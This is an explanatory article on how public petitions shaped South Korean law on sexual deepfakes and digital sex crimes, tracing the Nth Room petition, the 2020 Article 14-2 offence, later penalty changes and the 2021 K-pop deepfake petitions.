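# Public pressure and AI regulation in South Korea

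## Petitions, lawmaking and public attention in South Korea

South Korea has some of the world's strictest laws on sexual deepfakes and was among the first countries to pass a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to be of a real person. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI or editing software without that person's consent. The Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (Sexual Violence Punishment Act) sets out the criminal offences. Article 14 covers secretly filmed sexual images, and Article 14-2, added in 2020, covers faked ones. The Network Act, which covers information and communications networks, sets out online platforms' duties on illegal content. Parliament passed the general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and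 it took effect on 22 January 2026.

Parliament passed most of the deepfake provisions within weeks of a public outcry, which followed campaigns going back to protests against hidden cameras in the 2010s. The AI Basic Act took more than four years. Whether public anger sets parliament's agenda, or experts, officials or companies do, depends partly on the ordinary lawmaking process and partly on the online petition systems that campaigners have used since 2017.

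### How a bill becomes law

The National Assembly is a single chamber of 300 members who serve four-year terms. Each Assembly is numbered. The 20th sat until May 2020, the 21st until May 2024, and the 22nd has sat since then. A member needs the signatures of nine colleagues to propose a bill. The government can also submit bills, and a committee can draft its own.

*법률안의 국회심의* (법제처, 2026), a chapter in the Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook, is the standard account for officials of how the National Assembly reviews bills. The Speaker sends each bill to the standing committee that oversees the relevant ministry. Bills on criminal law, including changes to Article 14-2, begin in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee because it oversees the Ministry of Justice. Bills on online platforms or on AI in general usually begin in the committee for science, ICT and broadcasting.

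The committee gives public notice of the bill, for at least 10 days if it amends an existing law and 15 if it creates a new one. Professional staff write a review of its merits and problems. Members hold a general debate and then send the bill to a subcommittee, which can rewrite it, demand documents from the government and call witnesses. For a wholly new law, the committee must also hold a hearing, unless it votes not to, and must go through the text article by article. The committee then decides by a majority of the members present, who must make up more than half of the committee.

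Several members often propose bills on the same subject. The committee then merges them into a single "alternative" bill in its chair's name and discards the originals. According to the handbook of the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처), committees seldom reject a bill outright, and most of the bills they discard have been merged into an alternative. Committees treat petitions the same way, so a successful petition appears in the Assembly's records as discarded because an alternative reflected it.

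Bills from other committees go next to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks them for conflicts with the constitution and other laws and tidies the wording. Since September 2021 the National Assembly Act has limited it to these tasks. If it holds a bill for 60 days without good reason, the original committee can ask the Speaker to send the bill to the full Assembly. A bill on platforms therefore has to get through two committees, while a criminal bill stays with one. The full Assembly, or plenary, votes last. Members rarely object to what a committee has approved, and according to the handbook, most bills in effect become law at the committee stage. The president then has 15 days to promulgate the law or send it back.

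An amendment that the main parties agree on can pass within a few weeks of its proposal because the compulsory waits are short. A committee must normally wait 15 days before taking up an amendment, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee must wait five days before taking up bills from other committees. Either committee can vote to waive its wait if the matter is urgent. If the parties disagree, a three-fifths vote can put the bill on a fast track, but the first committee can still take up to 180 days and the second up to 90.

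Most bills never pass. Asia Economy's *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%* reported in May 2024 that the 21st Assembly had passed 2,963 of the 25,857 bills before it, or 11.4 per cent, the lowest rate on record. An AI bill was among those that lapsed at the end of the term, so its supporters had to start again from the proposal stage. Whether a bill passes in three weeks or waits for years depends mostly on whether the parties on the committee want to schedule it, a decision that public pressure can influence.

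### The two petition systems

President Moon Jae-in's government opened a petition site for the Blue House, the presidential office, on 19 August 2017, his hundredth day in power. Anyone could post a petition anonymously, as Lee Hyo-jin (2022) described when the site was about to close. The presidential office gave an official reply to any petition that gathered 200,000 signatures in 30 days. Users posted about 17,000 petitions a month, according to the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) study *국민청원 데이터에 기반한 SW분야 이슈 분석* (2019).

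The Blue House petition site had no basis in statute and its replies were not binding, but petitions there could still influence parliament. Kim Bong-gi, in *The 'Minsik Law' Passed by Public Petition Power*, credits one with the passage in 2019 of a law that raised penalties for traffic accidents involving children and made speed cameras compulsory. In March 2020, as the law took effect, a new petition on the same site asked the government to revise it.

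The Blue House petition site closed in May 2022, when Moon left office. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, did not bring it back, saying that displaying petitions in public had stirred up conflict. Its replacement, National Proposals, kept most submissions confidential. People who wanted their petitions seen publicly went to the National Assembly instead. Na and Lee's *Impact of Abolishing 'Moon Government Blue House National Petition'* found from Assembly records that petitions submitted there rose from 29 in February 2022 to 730 in May and 897 in June.

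Parliament opened its own online petition system in January 2020. Until then, a citizen needed a member of the Assembly to sponsor a petition. Under the new system, a petitioner must first find 100 supporters within 30 days. Assembly staff then check the text and publish it, and the petition has 30 more days to reach the threshold, originally 100,000 signatures. An advisory panel to the Speaker had recommended 50,000 signatures in 90 days. The Assembly chose the stricter requirement to keep out frivolous petitions, according to *국민동의청원, 문턱은 낮추고 심사는 강제해야* (2020), a statement by the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (참여연대, PSPD).

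The Assembly cut the threshold to 50,000 signatures in December 2021 but kept the 30-day limit. The threshold has not changed since. In September 2026, a petition on visa rules passed it and went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee (Jung, 2026, *Petition calling for end to visa-free entry for Chinese tops 90,000 signatures*).

A petition that reaches the threshold goes to a committee, much as a member's bill does. The committee either drops it or sends it to the plenary, which votes on whether to adopt it. Park described these steps in the system's first weeks, in *Achieving 100,000 Signatures for National Assembly Petition Urging Presidential Impeachment*. Members are not obliged to enact what the petition asks for, and the committee has no firm deadline. The National Assembly Act gives it 90 days and one extension of up to 60, but another clause lets it vote for more time if it has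 "special reasons". Kim Yunjin pointed out in 2022, in *'Nominal' National Petition, Parliament Silent for 3 Years*, that this in effect allows unlimited extensions. Petitions still undecided when the Assembly's term ends lapse, as bills do. In November 2020 a lawmaker proposed carrying them over into the next Assembly, according to Yoon, in *The Voice of the People, We Go to the End*.

### How often petitions change the law

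PSPD (참여연대) obtained the Assembly's figures for the first eleven months and published them in *2,121건 국민동의청원 시도, 단 3건만 국회 처리* (2020). People had tried to start 2,121 petitions. Of these, 1,912 did not get 100 supporters in time and staff rejected another 44. Of the 165 that went on the site, 148 fell short of 100,000 signatures and 17 qualified, or 0.8 per cent of all attempts.

Seven of the seventeen petitions came before the 20th Assembly. It reflected one in law, the petition on sexual abuse in private chat rooms known as the Nth Room case. The committee rejected another, and the other five lapsed when the term ended a few months later. In the 21st Assembly, PSPD's statement of 2 December 2020 recorded ten qualifying petitions and no decisions. By the fuller count three weeks later, the Assembly had reflected one of the ten in law, four had not yet reached a committee's agenda, and five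 were waiting in subcommittee.

One of the waiting petitions, which qualified on 22 September 2020, called for a law to punish companies for fatal accidents at work. When the Legislation and Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject in December, it did not list the petition for discussion or invite the petitioner. Parliament still passed a law on workplace deaths in January 2021. Success rates measure only how petitions are handled, which can be a poor guide to whether their causes succeed.

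Few online petitions succeeded. By June 2022, by Kim Yunjin's count, the Assembly had decided five petitions since the system opened and reflected two of them in law. None of the 11 that qualified in 2021 had moved forward in committee, and the oldest pending petition had waited 696 days. By May 2023, three years into the 21st Assembly, committees had decided roughly one in ten of its online petitions, and about 6 per cent had achieved their purpose. Of the paper petitions, which a member sponsors, committees had decided about 20 per cent, and about 16 per cent had achieved their purpose. Paper petitions more often concern a single district or organisation, so their requests may be easier to grant, but the gap suggests that one willing member can help a petition more than a very large number of signatures.

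The 6 per cent figure for petitions looks less dismal beside the 11.4 per cent of bills that passed in the same Assembly. But this comparison overstates how well petitions did relative to bills, because the figure for petitions includes those whose demands went into an alternative bill, while the figure for bills probably leaves out the many that committees merged in the same way.

Petitions compete for limited public attention, and a political crisis can take up most of it. Asia Economy's *Even National Petitions... 'Minsheng' Is Gone, Only 'Politics' Remains* counted the petitions that reached committees in the 22nd Assembly, but did not cover what the committees decided. In 2024, 12 were on everyday matters such as health, schools and safety, and three were on politics. President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him. In the first weeks of 2025, seven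 petitions were on everyday matters and 13 were on politics. A petition by kindergarten teachers against a pay cut had stalled at 21,745 signatures, and one of the teachers blamed the flood of political petitions.

Committees can also move quickly on a petition when the majority finds it useful. In July 2024 the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, chaired by an opposition member, held hearings on a petition to impeach Yoon. The chair's opponents responded with a petition to expel him from the Assembly. It gathered 56,786 signatures, according to Asia Economy's *'Democratic Party Dissolution', 'Jeong Cheong-rae Dismissal'... All National Petitions Surpass 50,000 Signatures*, and he said he would welcome a hearing on it as well.

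### Two celebrity petitions in 2025

The actor Kim Sae-ron died in February 2025, aged 24, after several YouTubers had posted repeatedly about her private life. On 24 February a petitioner identified only as Jeong asked the Assembly to regulate malicious videos by YouTubers who act as entertainment reporters. Choi (2025) reported in *Over 50,000 sign petition vs entertainment YouTubers following actress Kim Sae-ron's death* that the petition had passed 50,000 signatures by 14 March. SCMP's *Petition in South Korea demanding laws against celebrity bullying gains traction* gives a later total of more than 57,000.

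Gathering the signatures took less than three weeks. The 90 days for committee review would have run out around the middle of June, and a 60-day extension would have run out in August. After that, the committee could keep the petition until the Assembly's term ends in 2028. To produce a law, members would still have had to turn the demand into a bill and get it through every stage from subcommittee to plenary.

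The other petition asked the Assembly to raise the upper age limit in the statutory rape law from 16 to 19, with minimum prison terms of two years for indecent acts and five for rape. A petitioner filed it on 31 March 2025, the day the actor Kim Soo-hyun held a press conference to deny that he had had a relationship with a minor. It had more than 30,000 signatures in under two days (Lee Jung-joo, 2025, *Petition to amend statutory rape law follows Kim Soo-hyun press conference*) and 33,643 by the afternoon of 2 April (Inquirer, *Petition to amend statutory rape law follows Kim Soo-hyun's press con*). The petitioner wanted to call the amendment the "Kim Soo-hyun Prevention Act", although no court had found against him and he was suing his accusers for 12 billion won, about 8 million dollars.

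It is unclear whether the Assembly went on to decide either petition.

### Public attention and expert forecasts

Political scientists use "public salience" to mean how much attention the public gives an issue at a given time. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s through studies of disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. A policy window, in John Kingdon's work on the United States Congress, is a short period in which a change can pass because officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. Fifty thousand signatures are evidence of the problem and perhaps of the mood, but a committee still needs a draft it can adopt, and the window may close before anyone has written one.

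Experts can also set the agenda by forecasting a harm before it happens. Researchers would publish an assessment of a technology's likely effects, a ministry or advisory panel would turn it into a draft, and a committee would hear from specialists and companies. The law would take effect before there were victims, so the key documents would predate any scandal and few members of the public would have signed a petition. Mixed cases are also likely. A draft that experts wrote years earlier may sit in committee until a focusing event gives members a reason to pass it, so it matters who wrote the text and when, as well as what prompted the vote.

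Petitions are a poor basis for forecasts. SPRi searched Blue House petitions from October 2017 to September 2019 and found 2,050 about software, about 0.5 per cent of the total. It sorted them into six themes, including cryptocurrency, personal data and the games industry, and concluded that a petition in such a specialised field was very unlikely to reach 200,000 signatures, whatever its merits. Petitioners interested in AI focused mainly on research and development, while those interested in blockchain, the technology behind the cryptocurrencies that many Koreans had bought, focused on regulation.

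## The Nth Room petition and the first deepfake offence, 2015 to 2020

South Korean women campaigned for years against secretly filmed sexual images before parliament dealt with faked ones. A website founded in 1999 drew over a million users and hosted thousands of nonconsensual videos of women, according to Human Rights Watch's *My Life is Not Your Porn* (2021). It lasted until 2016, and by then women had begun to expose such sites in public. At a rally in September 2024, Kim Yeo-jin, head of the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, recalled that campaign and the later scandals over file-sharing companies, a nightclub and university group chats. By her account, the government replaced the word *molka*, which comes from comedy and suggests a prank, with "illegal filming". It also set up support for victims, and the police and the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which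 reviews online content, created special teams.

### The hidden-camera protests

Tiny cameras that look like clocks, coat hooks or coffee cups are cheap in South Korea. Men have hidden them in toilets, changing rooms and hotels to film women, and some have sold the footage. According to Human Rights Watch, cases of filming without consent rose from 585 in 2008 to 6,615 in 2017, and their share of all sexual violence cases rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Police arrested 5,437 people for digital sex crimes in 2017, but only 119 of them, about 2 per cent, were jailed.

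In May 2018 a young woman secretly photographed a nude male model and posted the picture online. Police arrested her within days, and in August a court sentenced her to ten months in prison. Many women concluded that the police could find offenders quickly when the victim was a man. An anonymous group that had formed on Twitter organised six marches through Seoul, where women chanted "My life is not your porn". About 30,000 people joined the march on 9 June, the largest women-led protest the country had seen.

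Seoul's city government announced that it would inspect all 20,554 of its public toilets every day and increase the number of inspection staff from 50 to 8,000. Parliament amended Article 14 in December 2018, about six months after the largest march, to cover more acts and raise penalties. One expert told Human Rights Watch that the government had carried out about 60 per cent of the reforms it promised. Sentences were still light in 2020, when 79 per cent of people convicted of filming intimate images without consent received a suspended sentence, a fine or both.

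These reforms mainly addressed secret filming, because that was what women had protested against. But women were already finding faked images of themselves. In a Human Rights Watch survey conducted from November 2019 to January 2020, one respondent wrote that someone had attached her face to a stranger's naked body. The survey gathered its 554 responses mostly through social media, so its results cannot be used to estimate how common this was.

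### Faked images before 2020

Article 14 punishes filming someone's body against their will if the image could arouse sexual desire or cause shame. It did not cover pasting a woman's face onto another person's naked body, because her own body had not been filmed. According to Cho and Song's *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns*, prosecutors before 2020 could bring only charges of defamation or distributing obscene material, both of which had strict requirements.

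Obscenity charges were a poor substitute for a deepfake offence. The legal researcher 이 (2024), in *성폭력처벌법 제14조의2 허위영상물에 해당하지 않는 딥페이크(Deepfake) 음란물에 대한 형사법적 대응 방안*, studied the fakes that still fall outside that offence and have to be prosecuted under older laws. The Criminal Act sets a maximum of one year in prison for distributing obscene pictures, and the Network Act sets the same maximum for obscene material online. It is doubtful whether a digital file counts as a picture under the Criminal Act. The Sexual Violence Punishment Act's offence of sending obscene messages applies only if the image reaches the person the sender is targeting.

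If the charge is obscenity, the law also does not recognise the woman in the picture as a victim, because obscenity law protects public morals. She can report the image, but according to 이, she cannot use the support services for victims of sex crimes, such as those that get images deleted. A court cannot place a person convicted only of obscenity on the sex offenders' register or bar them from certain jobs.

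Some members of the Assembly had tried to close the gap long before the petition. Bill 2011983, to amend the Sexual Violence Punishment Act, dates from 14 February 2018, before the street protests began. Its stated reasons concerned people who make sexual fakes of their acquaintances. According to Kim Jong-hwa's *The Shadow of the Digital Age*, members later proposed several amendments to punish sexual deepfakes directly, and civic groups asked for such a law. None of the proposals had passed by the start of 2020.

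Other bills were also waiting. Yoon So-ha of the small left-wing Justice Party had proposed heavier sentences and penalties for online services that failed in their duties, and Yoo Seung-hee of the governing Democratic Party wanted to make services delete reported images at once. A bill by Jin Sun-mi, also a Democrat, would have raised penalties for repeat offenders. Jeon, in *Bills Are Flooding In... But Reluctant to Hold the Plenary Session*, traced all three to the earlier scandals over the website and the file-sharing companies, when the government and the ruling party had promised drastic measures. Parliament therefore had proposals on both faked and filmed images, but the committee had not acted on them.

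### The Nth Room case

The Nth Room was a network of chat rooms on Telegram, an encrypted messaging service, that operated from mid-2017 to March 2020. Its operators approached young women and girls on social media, often with offers of part-time work, and obtained revealing photographs and personal details from them. They then threatened to expose their victims unless they produced sexual images, which became more violent and degrading over time. Viewers paid in cryptocurrency, up to 1.5 million won (about 1,200 dollars) for the most expensive room.

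In the lecture *After the Nth Room*, Bae (2025), a criminologist who had worked for the prosecution service, says two female university students working as undercover reporters entered the rooms and exposed the abuse before the police or any government agency did. A reporter at the newspaper *Hankyoreh* was also among the first to uncover it, according to Schwartz (2025) in *Cloud Backlash*. The press had reported the case by November 2019, but similar rooms stayed open. Bae says police and prosecutors had ignored earlier reports and left victims to collect the evidence.

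By the end of a special investigation in December 2020, the authorities had confirmed 1,154 victims, about 61 per cent of them in their twenties or younger. Courts sentenced the two main operators to 42 and 34 years in prison. In the 42-year case, judges treated a group behind a digital sex crime as a criminal organisation for the first time, according to Yang (2024) in *Amendments to Digital Sex Crime Laws in South Korea*. Police arrested another 3,757 people, of whom 245 went to prison. The press and campaigners often put the number of users at 260,000, but this estimate counted people in several rooms more than once.

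The Nth Room was mainly a blackmail case in which victims were forced to produce real images of themselves, though some press reports described it as a deepfake case. People sold deepfakes in other rooms on the same service, and these came up in the parliamentary debate because the petitioner mentioned them.

### The first petition to qualify

On 2 January 2020 a petition on the Blue House site asked for an international police investigation of the Nth Room. It passed the 200,000 signatures needed for an official reply. On 15 January, five days after the National Assembly opened its own petition site, a petitioner identified only as Choi posted a petition there titled "Resolving Telegram Digital Sex Crimes". On 10 February it became the first petition on the Assembly's site to reach the 100,000 signatures then required, as Kim Ga-yeon reported in *"Telegram n번방 Punishment" National Assembly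 Petition Surpasses 100,000 Signatures* (n번방 is Korean for "Nth Room").

Choi made three demands:

- The police should investigate together with forces in other countries.
- Investigative agencies should set up units for digital sex crimes and write a manual for handling cases, including how to avoid harming victims further.
- There should be strict sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes.

None of the demands mentioned deepfakes, but the text before them did. Choi wrote that some rooms produced and sold sexual deepfakes of celebrities, online broadcasters and the users' own acquaintances, while others traded secretly filmed images. The petitioner argued that the abuse went far beyond the Nth Room.

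On 9 February, the day before the petition qualified, the police announced 66 arrests over sexual abuse material on Telegram, 16 of them of operators and accomplices and 50 of people who had distributed or possessed material. On 11 February Lee In-young, the Democratic Party's leader in the Assembly, promised to finish legislation quickly, according to Heo's *I Promise the People to Legislate Punishment for the 'Nth Room Case'*. Lee said that the plenary had adopted only 27 petitions, about 1 per cent, and that the new system was meant to improve on this record. A general election was due on 15 April, and this first petition to qualify also tested the Assembly's promise to take petitions seriously.

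### Three demands and three committees

Speaker Moon Hee-sang divided the petition among three committees. He sent the demand for international police work to the Public Administration and Security Committee and the demand for special units and a manual to the Women and Family Committee. Those two committees passed the demands to the interior and gender equality ministries. Only the demand for strict sentencing went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee as a matter for legislation. Lee Ji-eun's *Kim Do-eup: Never Ignored the Nth Room Petition* took this account from a statement by Kim, a committee member from the conservative United Future Party, who was answering his critics.

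The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the petition in the first days of March, and the plenary passed the resulting law on 5 March. The law added Article 14-2, which made sexual deepfakes a separate crime.

Newspaper quotations from the subcommittee debate caused an outcry. Much of the discussion was about people who make deepfakes and keep them to themselves. Jeong Jeom-sik of the United Future Party asked whether the law should punish even those who enjoy such videos alone. According to Kim Jong-hwa, Vice Justice Minister Kim Oh-soo said that young people often did such things on their own computers. One official said that someone might think of such a video as a work of art. Kim Jong-hwa attributed this remark to Kim In-gyeom, a senior court administrator, but Jeon and Heo, in *Is Strong Punishment Possible for the 'n번방' Case?*, attributed it to the vice minister. Kim In-gyeom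 admitted that he did not know much about the subject, which he said was also called the Nth Room case.

These remarks raised a serious question about whether making a deepfake without sharing it should be a crime. Secret filming intrudes on a real person even if nobody else sees the result, while a faked image that stays on its maker's computer may never affect the person it shows. But a woman cannot know whether such a file exists, how securely its maker keeps it or who else will get hold of it. The remarks reported in the press mostly concerned the maker's freedom, and nobody is quoted as putting the woman's side. The committee made producing a deepfake a crime only if the maker meant to distribute it. Parliament removed that requirement in 2024.

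Kim Do-eup reportedly asked whether parliament had to make a law just because someone had submitted a petition. Civic groups and some newspapers accused the committee of narrowing the petition and rushing it through. Kim replied on 23 March that he had been asking whether existing law could already punish the conduct, and that a committee should ask this before writing a new law. He said he had then agreed that the case was serious and had helped amend and pass the law.

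The critics had the stronger case. Kim was right that police cooperation and a manual are government tasks that need no new law. But the petitioner had asked for stricter sentencing for digital sex crimes in general, and the committee created one new offence for one kind of image. The law did not cover blackmail with real images, the main crime in the Nth Room, or people who possessed or watched such material. The bills on platforms and heavier sentences made no progress. Parliament dealt with the blackmail and the viewers eight weeks later, so there was no legal obstacle to doing so in March. The committee probably chose deepfakes because existing law most plainly fell short there and members had already proposed bills.

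The petition had also asked for sentencing guidelines, but in South Korea a commission attached to the Supreme Court writes those. Parliament sets the maximum and sometimes the minimum penalty for each crime. A parliamentary committee that wanted to respond to the demand could raise penalties or create offences, and it had considerable freedom to choose which.

### The 2020 text of Article 14-2

The first version of Article 14-2 applied to images, videos and recordings of a person's face, body or voice that someone had edited, combined with other material or otherwise processed. The result had to be in a form that could arouse sexual desire or cause shame. The article did not mention artificial intelligence, so it covered ordinary photo editing as well as deepfakes in the narrow sense. It created three offences:

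- Making such material against the person's will, with the intention of distributing it, carried up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about 42,000 dollars.
- Distributing it against the person's will carried the same penalty. This applied even if the person had agreed to the editing at the time. "Distributing" included selling, renting, giving and showing in public.
- Distributing it online for profit against the person's will carried up to seven years in prison, with no option of a fine.

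Attempts were also punishable. The prosecution had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material, but not that anyone had shared it. A man who made faked images only for himself committed no offence under this article.

Yang summarises lawyers' criticism of the phrase "sexual desire or shame", which also appears in Article 14. They argue that it ties the crime to old ideas about a woman's purity and requires her to feel shame before the law treats her as a victim. A panel under the Ministry of Justice later recommended replacing similar wording in the offence of sending obscene messages. According to 이, investigators usually drop a deepfake sex crime case if they cannot recognise the woman in the image, even when her friends can identify her from the name or details posted with it.

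The cabinet approved the law on 17 March, the government promulgated it on 24 March, and it took effect on 25 June 2020. The plenary had voted 24 days after the petition qualified and 50 days after Choi posted it. By then, the 2018 bill on faked images of acquaintances had waited more than two years. Lawmakers already knew about deepfakes, but the petition made the committee put them on its agenda.

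### The arrests of March 2020

Most of the public anger over the Nth Room came after parliament had passed the deepfake law. In mid-March police arrested the man who ran the paid rooms. On Friday 20 March someone posted a Blue House petition asking the government to publish the names of all 260,000 users. By Sunday morning it had 1.05 million signatures, according to Inquirer's *Public anger grows in S. Korea over Telegram underage sexual abuse ring* (2020). The petitioner argued that the crime would recur if the customers went unpunished. The largest Blue House petition on the case reached 2,715,626 signatures, about 27 times the number the Assembly petition had needed.

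After the arrest and the millions of signatures, officials did some of what the petitioner had asked for in January. The head of the police promised a unit to work with foreign police forces and technology companies, and a task force with expertise in crimes against children, according to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Online Sexual Abuse Case Illustrates Gaps in Government Response* (2020). The Ministry of Justice apologised for its past "lukewarm response" to digital sex crimes. These announcements answered the two demands that committees had passed on to ministries.

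Parliament's committee for science, ICT and broadcasting held an emergency meeting on 25 March. Koo reports in *260,000 n-bunbang Members, Public Disclosure and Punishment Needed* that its members agreed the government should identify and punish the users. In the five days to 30 March, members submitted five bills on digital sex crimes. Two of them, one from each main party, proposed life imprisonment and a new crime of organising digital crime. Jeon found that many of the new bills repeated ones already pending.

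Every large party put the issue in its election manifesto, but few members wanted to vote before the election. Sim Sang-jung, leader of the Justice Party, asked the Speaker on 30 March for a session devoted to the Nth Room. Jeon reports in *Hold a One-Point National Assembly Session on n번방 Before the General Election* that she told him the public held politicians largely responsible for the spread of such crimes. The Speaker said he agreed. But only 13 of the 290 sitting members had backed the idea by then, and the rest were busy campaigning in their constituencies.

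Meanwhile, Seo Seung-hee, then head of the Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, wanted possession to be made a crime, so that people would understand that watching such material is itself a form of sexual violence. She also wanted threats to distribute it to be made a crime. The lawyer Lee Eun-ui complained that the parties were responding hastily to public opinion and had little to say about how the law would work.

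### The laws of April and May 2020

The government published its own plan on 23 April. In a comparison that Yang reproduces, officials explained that earlier measures no longer fitted because they were designed for individuals who filmed strangers with hidden cameras and posted the results on open websites. The newer crimes involved deepfakes and images that victims had made under threat. Organised groups with paying members shared these in closed chat rooms on foreign services and kept abusing the same victims.

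On 29 April, two weeks after the election, the outgoing Assembly passed changes to the Sexual Violence Punishment Act and the Criminal Act, and the government promulgated them on 19 May. The maximum penalty for secret filming, and for distributing the images, rose from five years in prison or a fine of 30 million won to seven years or 50 million won. Distributing filmed images online for profit, which had carried up to seven years, now carried at least three. Article 14 now explicitly covered images that people had taken of themselves, if someone else distributed them without consent. The changes also created both offences that Seo had asked for. Possessing, buying, storing or viewing illegally filmed or distributed sexual images now carried up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. Under a new Article 14-3, threatening to use such images carried at least one year in prison,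 and at least three if the threat forced the victim to do something.

The same package raised the age of consent from 13 to 16, as Jung Min-ho reported in *Parliament approves raising the age of consent to 16*. For victims aged 13 to 15, the change applied only to offenders aged 19 or over. Preparing to commit rape also became a crime under the Criminal Act. A separate amendment to the law on protecting children and young people replaced the term "obscene material" with "sexual exploitation material". Bae considers this change the most important result of the campaign because it moved attention from the victims' conduct to the offenders'.

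The possession clause had weaknesses from the start. A defendant could claim that he had opened a video by mistake or did not know how it was made, and prosecutors would find this hard to disprove. Yang also points out that the clause probably did not cover someone who hacked into a woman's online storage and watched videos she had made of herself, because nobody had filmed or distributed them illegally. Courts used both the new and older laws against users of the rooms, but seldom imposed severe sentences. Schwartz cites a newspaper's study of 378 ordinary participants, in which prison terms averaged 13.2 months and courts suspended 61.9 per cent of those terms.

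The 20th Assembly passed a second group of laws, on online companies, at its last plenary session on 20 May. The amended Network Act and Telecommunications Business Act required companies to act against illegal sexual images and allowed the authorities to penalise those that did not. The Network Act bill passed 16 days after deliberation began, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted amendment to Network Act including content moderation requirements*. Companies and other critics complained of private censorship, haste and unfairness to domestic firms such as Naver and Kakao, according to Jo's *'n Beonbang Prevention Act' Passes Plenary Session Amid Controversy*. Schwartz writes that some Korean feminists were also wary of giving platforms and the state more power to monitor what people sent each other. The complaint about unfairness to domestic firms had some merit, since the abuse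 had taken place on a foreign service over which Korean investigators had little authority.

Two more Nth Room petitions reached the Assembly. The last asked for heavier punishment and public naming of people who abused minors on Telegram. Lee Seungjin's *Third National Assembly Public Petition on the 'n번방' Case* reported that the petition was posted on 23 March and that the Assembly referred it to four committees, including the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, on 16 April. The 20th Assembly recorded only one online petition as having been reflected in law, so this one must have lapsed or been rejected. Parliament still raised penalties before the term ended. In its records, the Assembly credits the first petition with the narrow deepfake offence but credits none of the petitions with the much broader laws that followed.

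### Filmed and faked images after May 2020

The April package barely changed the law on deepfakes. It added one clause to Article 14-2, raising the maximum penalty by up to half for habitual offenders. The possession and viewing clause went into Article 14 and referred only to filmed images and copies of them. The new offence of using images to threaten someone also referred to filmed material. Threats made with a deepfake still fell under the older offence of intimidation, which carried at most three years in prison or a fine of five million won.

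For an adult victim, the law after these changes was as follows, by Yang's text of the articles.

| Conduct | Filmed images (Articles 14 and 14-3) | Faked images (Article 14-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Making them without consent | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, only with intent to distribute |
| Distributing them without consent | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | Up to 5 years or 50 million won |
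| Distributing them online for profit | At least 3 years | Up to 7 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing them | Up to 3 years or 30 million won | No offence |
| Using them to threaten someone | At least 1 year | Not covered |

In March, the maximum prison terms for making and distributing images were the same whether the images were faked or filmed. Higher penalties for filmed images had become law by 19 May, five weeks before the deepfake offence, Article 14-2, took effect. Anyone convicted under Article 14-2 in its first four years therefore faced a lower maximum than someone convicted of the equivalent offence involving filmed images.

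Members knew about deepfakes, since they amended Article 14-2 in the same law and the government's plan of 23 April had named them as a new form of the crime. By April, the press had also criticised the March law for leaving out people who possessed deepfakes. Members may still have held the view, which several had expressed in March, that the private use of faked images was not a matter for criminal law. The simpler explanation is that millions of people had signed petitions about customers who paid to watch real victims, and the new clause dealt with those customers.

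Buying, keeping or watching a sexual deepfake of an adult was not an offence under either Article 14 or Article 14-2. In August 2024, Asia Economy's *Punishment for Possession of Deepfake Sexual Crime Materials* reported that the law on possession still applied only to material filmed with a camera. The law on protecting children and young people also covers depictions that clearly look like minors, so a sexual deepfake of a child could fall under its stricter rules, including those on possession. The platform duties in the Telecommunications Business Act covered the faked images defined in Article 14-2 as well as filmed ones.

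## The K-pop deepfake petition and the years without a new law, 2021 to early 2024

On 13 January 2021, less than seven months after Article 14-2 took effect, an anonymous petitioner asked the Blue House to investigate sexual deepfakes of female celebrities and to punish the people who made, distributed or watched them. More than 253,000 people had signed by five o'clock that afternoon, according to Daum News' *Calls mount to punish deepfake porn involving female celebrities* (2021). The count passed 330,000 within a day and finished at about 390,000, nearly four times as many as the earlier deepfake petition that had led to Article 14-2.

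### The petitions of early 2021

The petitioner wrote that many of those in the fakes were minors who had only just started their careers. Fans spread hashtags calling for strong punishment and reported the sites and apps where people made and shared the videos, according to IANS's *Anger mounts over deepfake porn targeting female celebs* (2021). Two days before the petition, the agency MLD Entertainment had threatened legal action against everyone distributing illegally filmed and manipulated images of one of its singers, as K-Soul (2021) reported in *Netizens call for more severe punishment against criminals*.

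The petitioner cited a report by the Dutch company Deeptrace, which had counted 14,678 deepfake videos worldwide and found that about a quarter of the people shown were K-pop singers. Lee repeats the petitioner's date for the count, October 2020, in *Calls mounting to punish deepfake porn distributors*, but IANS traces the findings to a 2019 report. The number of videos was therefore probably much higher by the time people were signing the petition.

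A rival petition had appeared the day before, about "real person slash", fan fiction that depicts homosexual relationships between real people, usually members of male K-pop groups. Some stories include rape, and some writers sell their stories on a paid platform. The petitioner wanted the government to punish people who wrote or read such stories about underage idols, and to regulate how the stories were distributed. About 178,000 people had signed by the afternoon of 13 January. An official at one entertainment agency told a newspaper that neither the stories nor the deepfakes were "a fandom culture" and that both were crimes. The comparison is weak in one respect, since nobody can mistake a story for a recording of real events. But many of the idols were minors, and the objection that strangers were selling sexual depictions of them applied to both.

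A third petition accused users of online communities popular with men of sharing photographs of ordinary women on hidden boards. It gathered about 230,000 signatures.

### The Blue House reply

Ko Joo-hee, head of the Blue House's Digital Communication Center, answered all three petitions on 10 March, as Lee reported in *Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material, Tracked and Strictly Punished*. Ko said police had been running a special crackdown on deepfakes since December 2020 and would pursue suppliers on Telegram and Discord as well as customers. A state support centre was helping victims around the clock. An amendment in January had also allowed the deletion of faked images without a request from the victim, which mattered because many victims did not know the images existed.

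Ko did not promise a new offence or a heavier penalty. On fan fiction, she said that the government first had to understand the situation, and that drawings of minors in sexual acts and deepfakes of real people were already illegal.

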